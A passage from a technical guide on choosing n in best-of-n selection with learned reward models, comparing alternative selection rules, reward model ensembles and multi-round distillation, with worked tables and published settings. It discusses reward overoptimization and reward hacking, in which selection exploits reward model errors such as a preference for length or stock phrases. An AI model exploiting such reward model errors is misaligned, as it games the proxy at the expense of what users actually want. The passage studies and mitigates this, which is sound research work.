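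On the quantile scale, soft selection from a large pool behaves roughly like best-of-(λ − 1) when λ is about 5 or more, so λ works much like a cap on n. With λ = 8, for example, the winner's average quantile is 0.875 and the KL divergence is 1.08 nats, compared with 0.875 and 1.09 nats for best-of-7. This fits a 2026 test by Gui and colleagues, in which a plain cap on n did about as well as soft selection on ranks.

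Aminian and colleagues tested the soft rule with a language model of 1 billion parameters on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They used another language model's harmlessness scores as the true reward and raised n as high as 256. With a weak reward model, the true reward fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the fall. All the curves for the weak reward model stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 on the harmlessness scale, whereas the scale for the strong one ran from 0.50 to 0.85, so replacing the weak reward model would have helped far more than soft selection did.

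Their theory also supports this. When the reward model is perfect, softening only raises the upper bound on how far the result falls short of the best response, but when the model is imperfect, some values of λ can give a smaller upper bound than ordinary best-of-n. A smaller upper bound does not prove that the soft rule does better in a given case.

### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-Poisson, proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, makes the number of samples random. It draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others with average μ, and returns the response with the highest reward-model score. The winner's score quantile has the density

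(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1 − u))

which is very close to the exponential shape that gives the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. With two samples on average, best-of-Poisson wins 63.21% of comparisons on the reward-model score, and the best possible method with the same KL divergence wins 63.22%.

Ordinary best-of-n is already nearly optimal, as shown earlier, so changing the selection rule can gain little. Best-of-Poisson closes almost all of the remaining gap to the optimum, but it needs about 2.5 samples on average to reach the KL divergence of best-of-2 and about 17 to reach that of best-of-16. Yu and colleagues also note that best-of-Poisson improves little on best-of-n, and they give the same reason.

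Best-of-Poisson cannot achieve a higher expected true reward than the best fixed n, even when V(n) starts to fall at a small n. It chooses the number of samples without looking at the responses, so its expected true reward is a weighted average of V(n) over different values of n, which cannot exceed the highest V(n). Its practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, which suits a solver such as HedgeTune and allows finer control when the best n is 2 or 3.

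### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' theoretical analysis of best-of-n, described earlier, also led them to a new rule, which they call InferenceTimePessimism. The term "pessimism" comes from reinforcement learning on fixed data, where it means avoiding options whose value is uncertain. Their rule gives weight only to candidates that score above a threshold t, in proportion to the distance above it:

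weight = max(0, (r − t)/β)

The rule sets t so that the weights average 1 over the n candidates, and β controls how cautious the rule is. The table gives the rule's target selection probabilities for five candidates.

| β | Threshold t | Score 0 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
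| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 27% | 67% |
| 1 | −0.56 | 11% | 15% | 19% | 23% | 31% |

To draw from this distribution, the algorithm goes through the candidates, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. Finding the threshold only requires sorting the scores, so the rule needs no further model calls. With a larger β, the algorithm accepts a candidate sooner and needs fewer responses.

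The advantage over best-of-n is that β limits the effect of extreme errors and n only sets the compute budget. Huang and colleagues prove that, with β fixed, the expected true reward stays above a certain level however large n becomes. The β that minimizes their bound is about ε/√C, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's responses and C is the coverage coefficient. Operators rarely know either number, so they have to tune β on data with true rewards, as they would tune n in best-of-n.

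Huang and colleagues compared pessimistic selection at its best β with best-of-8,192. They used four reward models on three sets of questions, mostly mathematics, and reported the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. On GSM8K with the small OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%. Pessimistic selection avoided this loss, but its 0.9% gain was within the margin of error. With a better reward model, pessimistic selection raised accuracy by 12.0% and best-of-8,192 by 12.1%. The two methods' error ranges overlapped in 11 of the 12 combinations of reward model and question set.

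This comparison gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, since Huang and colleagues tuned β but not n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) say that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the pessimistic rule in practice, with either better results or fewer samples. Yu and colleagues also call the pessimistic rule too conservative. Adam Block is an author of all three papers, so this criticism comes partly from one of the rule's inventors.

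### A random choice among the top scores

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. It draws n candidates, keeps the n/M (rounded up) with the highest reward-model scores, and returns one of them at random. With n = 64 and M = 5, it picks among the top 13.

M alone sets how selective the rule is. For large n, the winner comes from the top 1/M of the base model's scores, with an average score quantile of 1 − 1/(2M), and no response becomes more than M times as likely as under the base model. Increasing n further only brings the result closer to this limit, from which it differs by at most 1/n. The true reward therefore approaches the average of Q over the top 1/M, not the value of Q at its upper end.

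On the worked curve, this limit is 78.2% for M = 5, compared with 74.6% for the best fixed n. The new rule does better because its distribution is flatter. With M = 5 it is about as selective overall as best-of-8, but it makes the very top response only 5 times as likely as in a single draw, rather than 8 times. If the fault affected most of the top fifth, the new rule would lose this advantage.

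An operator who has not yet generated the candidates doesn't need 64 of them. The threshold rule described earlier, set at the 80th percentile, gives the same distribution with five draws on average, but it requires an estimate of that percentile for each prompt. An operator with a stored pool can skip that estimate because the other candidates show where the top fifth begins.

The guarantee is weak for typical reward models. Apart from constant factors, Sriraman and Block limit the shortfall in win rate to a sum of three terms:

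(part of the target out of reach at M) + M × ε + 1/n

Here ε is the share of pairs of base-model responses that the reward model ranks differently from the true reward. If the reward model is 75% accurate, M × ε is 1 at M = 4. No win rate can fall short by more than 1, so the formula then guarantees nothing, although the rule may work well. Sriraman and Block also expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when n does not need to grow, because M takes as much tuning as n.

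Selecting the eighth-highest score, which succeeds 82.6% of the time in the table above, takes the same idea further. It avoids the faulty region almost completely, but only because the worked curve gives that region's exact location. With a few hundred prompts, the best single rank is very uncertain, and choosing from a group of ranks loses less if the estimate is wrong. For training data, one can also keep several responses from the group.

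### Caution

Yu and colleagues still select the highest-scoring response, but they first lower the scores of unusual responses. Their method, called caution, measures how unusual each response is and subtracts a penalty from its score.

1. Record what the first layers of the reward model compute for ordinary responses. In the main experiments these were the first 10 layers, and the responses came from the base model itself, on at most 5,000 examples from the GSM8K training set. This takes no labels.
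2. Train a small second network to predict those internal values. It becomes accurate on ordinary responses and stays inaccurate on unusual ones.
3. For each new candidate, use the squared prediction error as the penalty, and return the candidate with the highest combined score.

Training took five passes over the data and needs a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The penalty takes roughly as much computation as the reward-model score, so scoring a candidate takes about twice as much as before. The operator has to use a separate set of responses to put the scores and penalties on a common scale, then choose the penalty's weight, from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only).

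| Weight of the penalty | Highest accuracy on GSM8K, any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

The paper's reported improvements of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative, and the larger one compares caution's highest accuracy with that of best-of-512. For someone choosing n, the best fixed n is a fairer baseline. In the main results, caution's highest accuracy was 82.6%, which is 3.3 percentage points above that baseline, and its accuracy was still 81.1% at n = 512. Yu and colleagues also swept the weight on GSM8K, so this gain is probably slightly too high.

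The penalty alone did surprisingly well, reaching 81.3% on GSM8K without the reward-model score. It beat the combination on the two other sets, with 13.6% against 12.3% on MATH-500 and 22.9% against 18.5% on BigBench-Hard, although the second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. At n = 512 on BigBench-Hard, where the reward model fails, accuracy fell as the reward model's weight rose, from 22.1% with the penalty alone to 11.0% with the combination and 1.7% with the reward model alone.

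Part of the gain comes from the penalty filtering out many responses that don't give the answer in the required form, which a few lines of code could do directly. Before training a second network, an operator should reject badly formatted candidates and measure the curve again, because the penalty may then add less.

The prediction target and the size of the predictor also affected accuracy. Predicting the internal values of a randomly initialized network, an older method for detecting unusual inputs, gave at most 74.9% at n = 512. A full-size predictor had half the prediction error of a lightweight one, but its highest accuracy was 80.3% instead of 82.7%, because it also predicted unusual responses well.

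Yu and colleagues found that combining caution with soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson or pessimistic selection on GSM8K gave results about as stable as caution alone. Softer selection added little once the penalty had lowered the misleading scores.

### Ensembles of reward models

Several reward models trained separately will make some different errors. If a bad response gets a very high score from only one of them, the disagreement is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of five reward models:

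- the average score;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose all five reward models give a good response a score of 1. A bad response gets 0.1 from four of them and 6 from the fifth. Its average is 1.28, so it wins under averaging. Taking the lowest score instead gives it 0.1, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives it −1.50. The good response still scores 1 under both of these rules, so it wins.

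The experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The five reward models learned from the same 46,000 comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. With reward models of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, selecting by the lowest score or with a variance penalty produced no visible overoptimization, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. Selecting by the average score still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. At n = 12,500, the true reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

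Yu and colleagues also cite less favorable evidence from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Both results are plausible, because an ensemble can only remove errors that its members don't share. Small reward models that differ by random seed may have many errors of this kind. But if the people who labeled the data preferred long answers, every member learns that preference, and they all give the wrong answer the highest score.

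Under the normal-error model, suppose a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and half the variance of its error is common to all ensemble members. Averaging five members raises accuracy to 79%, and no number of members can raise it above about 80%. At n = 16, this average raises the true gain from 1.25 to 1.40 standard deviations, while doubling n with a single reward model would raise it to 1.46. Scoring each candidate with four more reward models may still take less compute than generating 16 more responses if the reward models are much smaller than the base model.

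The main drawback of an ensemble is having to train and run several reward models. Yu and colleagues consider this prohibitive, since most organizations train only one per domain. Coste and colleagues point out that the members can be copies of one pretrained model, each needing only its own fine-tuning. In their tests, the ensemble's benefit persisted with larger reward models and more training data.

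Combining scores requires a common scale, since one ensemble member may score every response to a prompt 2 points lower than the others do. That member then always gives the lowest score, so selecting by the lowest score is the same as using that member alone. Subtracting each member's average score over the prompt's candidates removes this offset.

### Why theorists disagree about best-of-n

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can be suboptimal even with the best n, and Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The results are compatible because the goals and the measures of reward-model error differ.

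Huang and colleagues aim to maximize average true reward and assume the reward model has a small average squared error, ε². With the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, while that of pessimistic selection is proportional to ε. Cutting ε to an eighth therefore cuts the worst-case shortfall to a quarter for best-of-n and to an eighth for pessimistic selection.

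Sriraman and Block aim for the highest win rate and measure the reward model's error by the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. They argue that most reward models learn from comparisons, so people may never have assigned numerical true rewards. They also object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores.

Average true reward and win rate can rank methods very differently when rare responses are far better than the rest. Suppose 99% of responses have true rewards between 0 and 1, and the other 1% have a true reward of 100. A method that always returns one of the rare responses averages 100 and beats a single draw 99.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win. A method that returns the best of the ordinary responses averages at most 1 but still wins 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare responses of this kind, which barely affect the win rate.

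Changing the goal from win rate to average true reward also reverses the ranking of the alternatives. Sriraman and Block prove that pessimistic selection, even at its best β, can have a win-rate shortfall arbitrarily many times as large as their own rule's. But a small share of wrongly ranked pairs does not guarantee a high average true reward.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the average true reward and the win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. Their disagreement matters for letters, advice and creative writing, where some responses can be much better than others. The average true reward suits an operator who cares about occasional excellent responses, while the win rate suits one who cares about how often users prefer the selected response. Both papers give worst-case results, which provide little information about a particular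 reward model.

### When another rule is worth the trouble

With a stored pool of candidates and their true rewards, an operator can test any rule that uses only score ranks. The operator computes the average true reward at each rank, multiplies it by the rule's probability of choosing that rank, and adds up the results. This takes no new generations or labels, so comparing the top-M rule with the plain cap takes minutes. As when choosing n, the comparison should use prompts that were not used to set M.

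If capping n and changing the selection rule perform about equally, the cap is better because it also saves compute on every future prompt. A rule for the top ranks is worth adopting if the candidates already exist and the curve has a clear fault near the top. With only 4 or 8 candidates, the rules hardly differ.

A cautious selection rule suits an operator who can't retrain the reward model and finds that its top-scored responses still look unlike the rest after a format check. An ensemble suits a team that trains its own small reward models, especially on noisy labels. Choosing among the top scores instead of always taking the highest doesn't help when the reward model ranks fewer than half of the pairs correctly, as some reward models did on code.

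## Setting n for distillation data

When the selected responses become training data, the operator generates the n responses only once per prompt. But the student model trained on the selected ones also learns the reward model's errors, and each generation used to increase n could have been used for another prompt.

### What a student learns from winners

Fine-tuning on a set of responses raises the probability the student gives them. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a best-of-n distillation method from Google DeepMind, shows that fine-tuning on winners minimizes a KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the student. With enough data and a flexible enough student, single draws from the student would be distributed exactly like best-of-n winners. Their average true reward would be V(n), so the best n for serving would also be the best n for training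 data.

In practice, students fall short of this. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch drew eight responses to each prompt in two datasets, one with 106,754 dialogues. A 2.8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the winners was only slightly better than the base model. Sessa and colleagues also used n = 8 in a summarization experiment, where plain fine-tuning on winners reached lower score quantiles than methods with an additional training signal.

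Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch get that signal from the lowest-scored of the n responses. Their method trains the student until the winner has gained the right amount of log-probability relative to the loser. For best-of-n, this amount is on average

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is 18 nats at n = 8 and 298 nats at n = 64, so a large n sets a far more extreme target. Sessa and colleagues instead score the student's own responses during training and reward those with high score quantiles. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) relies on this kind of signal alone.

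Training on the winners also removes best-of-n's guarantee that no response becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, because fine-tuning carries habits from one prompt to another. If most winners open with a compliment, the student may learn to open with one even on prompts where the base model almost never did.

The student can be a different model from the base model. For *Llama 2*, Meta ran selection only on the largest chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on its winners. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea in *RAFT*, which repeats best-of-n selection and fine-tuning in rounds. A 2.7-billion-parameter model that started with an average reward-model score of −1.23 reached 0.74 when it learned from the winners of a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.21 when it learned from its own.

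The largest model in a family has no stronger model to learn from. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training the 405-billion-parameter model on code data it had generated did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs through automatic checks and tests and kept only those that passed.

Before increasing n, an operator can compare the student's true reward with that of the winners it learned from. If the student's reward is much lower, a better training method or more prompts will probably help more than better winners.

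### Prompts against n

With a budget of 64,000 generations, an operator can cover 8,000 prompts at n = 8 or 1,000 prompts at n = 64. The table gives the winner's average lead in reward-model score, in standard deviations of that score. It also gives the true gain, in standard deviations of true reward, for a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The last column uses the worked curve from the section on measurement, where many of the top-scored answers are wrong.

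| n | Prompts | Winner's lead in reward-model score, m(n) | True gain, normal errors | Right answers among the winners, worked curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32,000 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 62.1% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 71.7% |
| 8 | 8,000 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 74.6% |
| 16 | 4,000 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 71.9% |
| 32 | 2,000 | 2.07 | 1.46 | 66.2% |
| 64 | 1,000 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 60.4% |

Raising n from 8 to 64 cuts the number of prompts to an eighth. With normal errors, the gain rises by 65%, but on the worked curve the responses get worse.

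Prompts are rarely free, and the more they cost, the smaller the share of them lost by raising n. Suppose people write the prompts, and each one costs as much as 40 generations. A budget equal to the price of 64,000 generations then pays for 1,333 prompts at n = 8 or 615 at n = 64, so the larger n reduces the number of prompts by about half, instead of the seven eighths it would if prompts were free. Good prompts can also run out. Meta found that the supply of usable mathematics prompts shrank as the problems got harder. Reusing the prompts from an earlier stage of fine-tuning is an easy solution, but Nathan Lambert (2026) warns in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it can cause some overfitting.

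It is less clear how many prompts a student needs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on long reasoning responses. For a fixed number of training updates, repeating a smaller set of responses more often gave better results on hard mathematics and science questions than using a larger set with less repetition. That favors a small set of good winners. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that models trained on diverse data without repetition scored 5% lower than models trained on repeated data right after fine-tuning, and 5.94% higher after reinforcement learning. A small set may therefore be enough for a student that will be deployed without further training, but a poor choice for one that will be trained further.

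Dong and colleagues varied n with the number of prompts fixed at 2,048 per round, so n = 32 used four times as many generations per round as n = 8. At a temperature of 0.85, their 7-billion-parameter student's reward-model score rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with n = 8, 2.25 with n = 16 and 2.33 with n = 32. Going from n = 8 to n = 32 increased the student's gain in score by 11%, while m(n) increases by 45%.

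People also compared the n = 32 and n = 8 students, both trained at a temperature of 1.0, on 100 prompts. The n = 32 student won 40 comparisons, lost 24 and tied 36. This favors the larger n, but with only 64 decided comparisons, the result is barely outside the range expected from chance. The comparison also does not test n = 8 with four times as many training prompts, which would use the same number of generations as n = 32.

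### Keeping several responses per prompt

Fine-tuning can use more than one response to the same prompt, so an operator with a large pool can keep several. If the operator keeps the k highest-scored of n responses, any response can become at most n/k times as common, as in the rule that picks at random among the top scores. All three rows below use 64,000 generations to produce 8,000 training responses, so n/k = 8 in each.

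| Selection | Prompts | Average lead in reward-model score | Right answers, worked curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best 1 of 8 | 8,000 | 1.42 | 74.6% |
| Best 2 of 16 | 4,000 | 1.53 | 75.3% |
| Best 8 of 64 | 1,000 | 1.61 | 75.7% |

Keeping 8 of 64 gives slightly better responses than keeping 1 of 8 and avoids the sharp fall of best-of-64 on the worked curve. But the student trains on an eighth as many prompts, so keeping several responses is mainly useful when prompts are scarce or when a large pool already exists from measuring the curve.

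Several responses to one prompt add little if they are nearly the same. *ActICL* (2026), which selects by a task metric instead of a learned reward model, keeps 4,000 responses for each model, with at most two per prompt. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares selections of verified solutions, mostly from one shared pool, with equal numbers of training responses. It reports that the more diverse selection led to better generalization after reinforcement learning. With a learned reward model, selecting for diversity among the top k responses probably lowers quality less than selecting for it across the whole pool, since a response can be rare because it is wrong.

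Chow and colleagues built four training sets from the same 16 responses per mathematics problem. One kept the top-scored response, one kept all 16, one drew 16 at random with replacement, favoring high-scoring responses, and one kept a response chosen by majority vote. The resampled set works like soft best-of-n, because high-scoring responses can appear several times while lower-scoring ones can still be included.

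### Prompts without a good response

On some prompts all n responses are bad, and the winner is only the least bad or the most misleading. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 draws contain a right answer in only about 8% of cases, so at least 92% of the winners on such problems train the student on a wrong answer. Dropping these prompts avoids those errors but can remove the material the student needs.

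Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a 40% chance that a response is right, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. An operator with a correctness check drops every prompt that has no right response. At n = 8, 98% of the easy prompts and 8% of the hard ones remain, so the hard share of the training set falls from 50% to 7%. At n = 64, the hard share is 32%. Hard prompts are the best reason for a large n when a reliable check exists. The operator can draw 8 responses for every prompt and continue only on the prompts that still lack a right one.

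When Meta filtered code data for Llama 3, earlier versions of the model graded each selected response on correctness and style, one point each, and Meta kept only responses with both points. Benchmark performance fell at first, mainly because the filter disproportionately removed challenging prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they met both criteria, which restored the balance.

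Without a correctness check, poor winners have to be identified by their reward-model scores, which are not well suited to this. Lambert describes selecting either the top response for each prompt or the top responses overall from a table of scores. In his example with five prompts and four responses each, the five highest scores overall include two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6.

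Raw reward model scores are not comparable between prompts, so a threshold on them could drop a good prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score does not help, because the result shows only how far the winner scores above the average response, not whether it is good. A grader with fixed written criteria is better suited to deciding which prompts to keep. Meta used both reward model scores and a grader to judge the quality of Llama 3 training data, found that the two often disagreed, and kept the responses that either rated highly.

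A larger n does not reliably help on hard prompts when a reward model picks the response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found that best-of-n became less reliable on hard prompts as n grew. The experiment used a tiny model (270 million parameters), movie reviews and a sentiment classifier in place of human preferences, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't indicate its size in practice.

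### Rounds multiply

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of distillation makes the student at best as good as best-of-n from the starting model. Developers therefore often draw new candidates from the student and repeat, and the values of n multiply across rounds. If best-of-8 is distilled perfectly, the student's response falls below score quantile u of the original model with probability u⁸. The best of eight draws from the student then falls below that quantile with probability (u⁸)⁸ = u⁶⁴, the same as for best-of-64 from the original model. A third round with the same reward model gives best-of-512, at a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from the original.

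The table follows the worked curve through four perfect rounds.

| Rounds | Best-of-8 each round equals | KL (nats) | Right answers | Best-of-2 each round equals | KL (nats) | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Best-of-8 | 1.2 | 74.6% | Best-of-2 | 0.2 | 62.1% |
| 2 | Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 60.4% | Best-of-4 | 0.6 | 71.7% |
| 3 | Best-of-512 | 5.2 | 51.7% | Best-of-8 | 1.2 | 74.6% |
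| 4 | Best-of-4,096 | 7.3 | 50.2% | Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 71.9% |

With best-of-8, the student is best after one round of distillation and nearly back at the original 47.6% after three, although its average reward-model score rises every round. If the measured curve peaks at some n, each of r rounds should use about the r-th root of that n. For a peak at 64, that means one round of best-of-64, two of best-of-8, three of best-of-4 or six of best-of-2.

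Distilling over several rounds with a smaller n also saves generations. Reaching the equivalent of best-of-64 takes 64 generations per prompt in one round, but a total of 16 over two rounds and 12 over three or six. Each round adds a training run, so two or three rounds are often a reasonable compromise.

Selection at serving time multiplies n in the same way. If the distillation was perfect, a student trained on best-of-8 winners and then served with best-of-8 by the same reward model is equivalent to best-of-64 from the original model. An operator who plans to serve the student this way should therefore measure a new curve for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes Chow and colleagues' alternative, which trains the model on the quality of the response that best-of-n will return. Such a model needs only one good response among its n draws, so it can keep its responses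 more varied.

#### How far real rounds get

Because distillation is imperfect, each round multiplies the effective n by much less than n. Dong and colleagues needed 15 to 18 rounds with n = 8, and 10 to 12 with n = 16 or 32, before the reward-model score stopped rising. With perfect distillation, 15 rounds of best-of-8 would equal best-of-35 trillion, but the students' scores did not reach those of the responses selected in the first round.

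| Temperature | n | First-round winners, reward-model score | Final student, reward-model score | Different words per 100 words of student text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 58.1 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 58.8 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 60.5 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 61.1 |

The starting model scored 0.77 with 59.7 different words. At a temperature of 0.7, the final students scored much lower on the test prompts than on the training prompts, so overfitting caused part of the shortfall there.

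An operator can't know in advance how fully n will multiply across rounds for a particular student, but can test whether another round would help by sampling a small new pool from the student. On the worked curve, the student gets 74.6% right after one round of best-of-8. Best-of-2 from this student is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model, which gets 71.9% right, so a second round would do harm even at the smallest possible n.

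#### Temperature across rounds

Temperature also compounds over rounds of distillation. A student trained on responses sampled at a temperature of 0.7 reproduces their distribution when it is sampled at 1. If the operator keeps serving at 0.7, the student's output is as concentrated as the original model's at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, apart from the effect of selection. After three rounds of perfect distillation from samples drawn at 0.7, the student at a temperature of 1 behaves like the original at 0.34, and a token that originally had an 80% probability has 98%. Three rounds at 1.2 would instead lower that token's probability from 80% to 69%.

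Dong and colleagues found similar results. Students trained on candidates drawn at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.85 used less varied words than the starting model, while those trained on candidates drawn at 1.0 used more varied words. Sampling at a temperature close to 1 therefore avoids a gradual loss of variety, provided the base model still writes sensible text at that temperature.

### The reward model between rounds

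The calculation above assumes that the same reward model selects responses in every round. If developers retrain it on comparisons between the newest student's responses, later rounds no longer amplify exactly the same errors. In the new comparisons, people also judge responses that the old reward model scored too highly, which is the quickest way to correct those errors.

In each of six rounds for Llama 3, annotators compared responses from the latest models, and Meta fitted the reward model to all the preference data collected so far. The prompts became more complex as the model improved. For Llama 2, Meta scored each round with the best reward model available at the time. It also trained a more general reward model on public data to check whether those scores were drifting away from human preferences. Meta saw no drift and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

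*Fake it till You Make it* (2025) makes the same argument for image generators. It attributes overfitting in methods like RAFT to keeping the reward model fixed, and proposes retraining the reward model against the current generator's images between rounds.

Retraining does not undo every effect of repeated rounds. Up to the third version of the Llama 2 chat model, Meta trained each version only on winners from the one before. The model improved overall but lost some skills, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added top-scored responses from all earlier rounds to the training data and reported a considerable improvement but gave no figures. Reusing stored winners requires no new sampling, and mixing them in keeps the student closer to the original model.

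A team without the budget for new comparisons should treat all its rounds as one selection and keep the product of their n values below the measured peak.

### Published settings

Lambert calls this kind of training one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field. A dash in the table means that the method's main description gives no value.

| Work | n | Temperature | Responses used per prompt | Rounds |
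| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Llama 2* | — | Readjusted as the model changed | Highest-scored | Several |
| Dong and colleagues | 8, 16, 32 | 0.7, 0.85, 1.0 | Highest-scored | 10 to 18 |
| Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch | 8 | — | Highest- and lowest-scored | 1 |
| Sessa and colleagues, Gemma models | 2 | — | Higher-scored, plus one from the student | Continuous |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10 to 30 | — | Highest-scored | 6 |

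Other sources give similar values for n. An example command in NVIDIA's training software documentation draws 8 responses per prompt and keeps one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 4 to 64 as typical. *B-STaR* (2024), which trains mathematics models over many rounds, varied the temperature together with the minimum reward-model score for keeping a response. It settled on a temperature of 1.1 and a minimum score of −0.1, a score that is meaningful only for that reward model.

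Where developers explain their choice of n, their reasons are more useful than the values they chose. Dong and colleagues advise using the largest n that the computing budget allows, because the reward-model score of the winners always rises with n. They also advise using the highest temperature at which the base model still writes sensible text, with a larger n to make up for the lower average. They suggest finding that temperature by reading the selected responses from the first round, because their own model sometimes produced random symbols when the temperature was too high. The advice on n is safe only while the true reward rises along with the reward-model score.

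Sessa and colleagues argue that a single large n is hard to set because it eventually leads to overoptimization, takes a lot of compute to sample, and makes their training signal more sensitive to errors in the estimated score quantile. That signal depends on the quantile raised to the power n − 1. If the estimate is 0.95 and the true value is 0.90, the error multiplies a response's target probability by 1.2 at n = 4, 2.3 at n = 16 and 30 at n = 64.

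They therefore repeat best-of-2. The candidates come from a copy of the student that is slowly updated as the student learns, so there are no separate rounds. In a summarization experiment, they compared repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4 with single distillations of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. The reward-model score kept rising with repeated distillation but levelled off with single distillation, sooner for smaller n. At the same KL divergence, both methods reached about the same score quantile. Google DeepMind used a version of this method for several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

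When best-of-2 is repeated, the operator chooses when to stop instead of choosing n. The operator cannot tell when to stop from the reward-model score, and so has to measure the student's true reward at regular intervals and keep the best version.

For Llama 2, Meta plotted the highest and median reward-model scores for 1 to 100 responses and treated the gap between them as the potential gain. The gap shows diminishing returns in score but doesn't reveal overoptimization. Meta doesn't explain why it used a range of 10 to 30 for Llama 3. It left selection out for tool use, where its tests had shown no gains, which suggests testing each type of prompt separately before setting one n for all of them.

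### Signs of too large an n in the data

An operator can use a stored pool to measure how selection changes the responses, mostly without labels. The formula that computes true quality at each n also works for any other property of a response. The operator can replace the true reward with the response's length, its number of headings and lists, or a value that is 1 if it contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise, and plot the winners' average against n.

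Suppose the base model uses a stock phrase in 2% of its responses. If the reward model always preferred responses with the phrase, 15% of the winners would contain it at n = 8 and 73% at n = 64. Measuring 14% at n = 8 would mean that the reward model nearly always prefers responses with the phrase, while 3% would be harmless. If the phrase always won, it would appear in practically every response after three rounds of best-of-8 in which the model learned to match the winners exactly.

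Such habits build up in real training data. In the early rounds of Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in its mostly model-generated data. It wrote rules to remove or change some of these responses and limited the share of responses containing certain phrases. Meta doesn't connect the patterns to n, and people's preferences or the base model may have caused some of them. The plot against n can show which habits came from the base model, because those already appear at n = 1.

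Longer responses are the most familiar sign, but they don't always appear. In experiments by Dong and colleagues at a temperature of 0.85, the students' average response length was 157.7 with n = 8, 150.7 with n = 16 and 150.0 with n = 32, compared with 145.4 for the starting model. Word variety was the same for all three students. A limit on response length may have hidden some growth, but these figures give no reason to assume that a larger n always makes responses longer.

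Longer winners are not necessarily a fault either, since a complete answer may need more words. The operator can compare winners with other correct responses to the same prompts. If the winners are still longer, the reward model favors length itself.

The training method can make the student's responses longer than the winners it learned from. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that training only on the contrast between winners and losers tended to make very long responses more likely. The objective fixes only the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities, so the student can satisfy it while making both less likely, which shifts probability to other responses. Adding plain fine-tuning on the winners largely prevented this. If the student's responses are much longer than the winners, lowering n is probably the wrong remedy.

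Useful measures of lost variety are the number of different final answers among the top k, the share of winners that start with the same few words, and the share of near-duplicates. Meta removed near-duplicates from the Llama 3 data by grouping similar dialogues, ranking each group by quality and difficulty, and keeping a dialogue only if it was not too similar to those already kept. Running the same filter on the winners at n = 4, 16 and 64 shows whether the share it removes grows with n.

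An independent grader can reveal that the student is learning the reward model's errors, a problem that no such count covers. When Meta compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT, Llama 2's win rate was higher under Meta's own reward model than when GPT-4 was the judge. A gap like this that widens from one round to the next is a sign of the problem.

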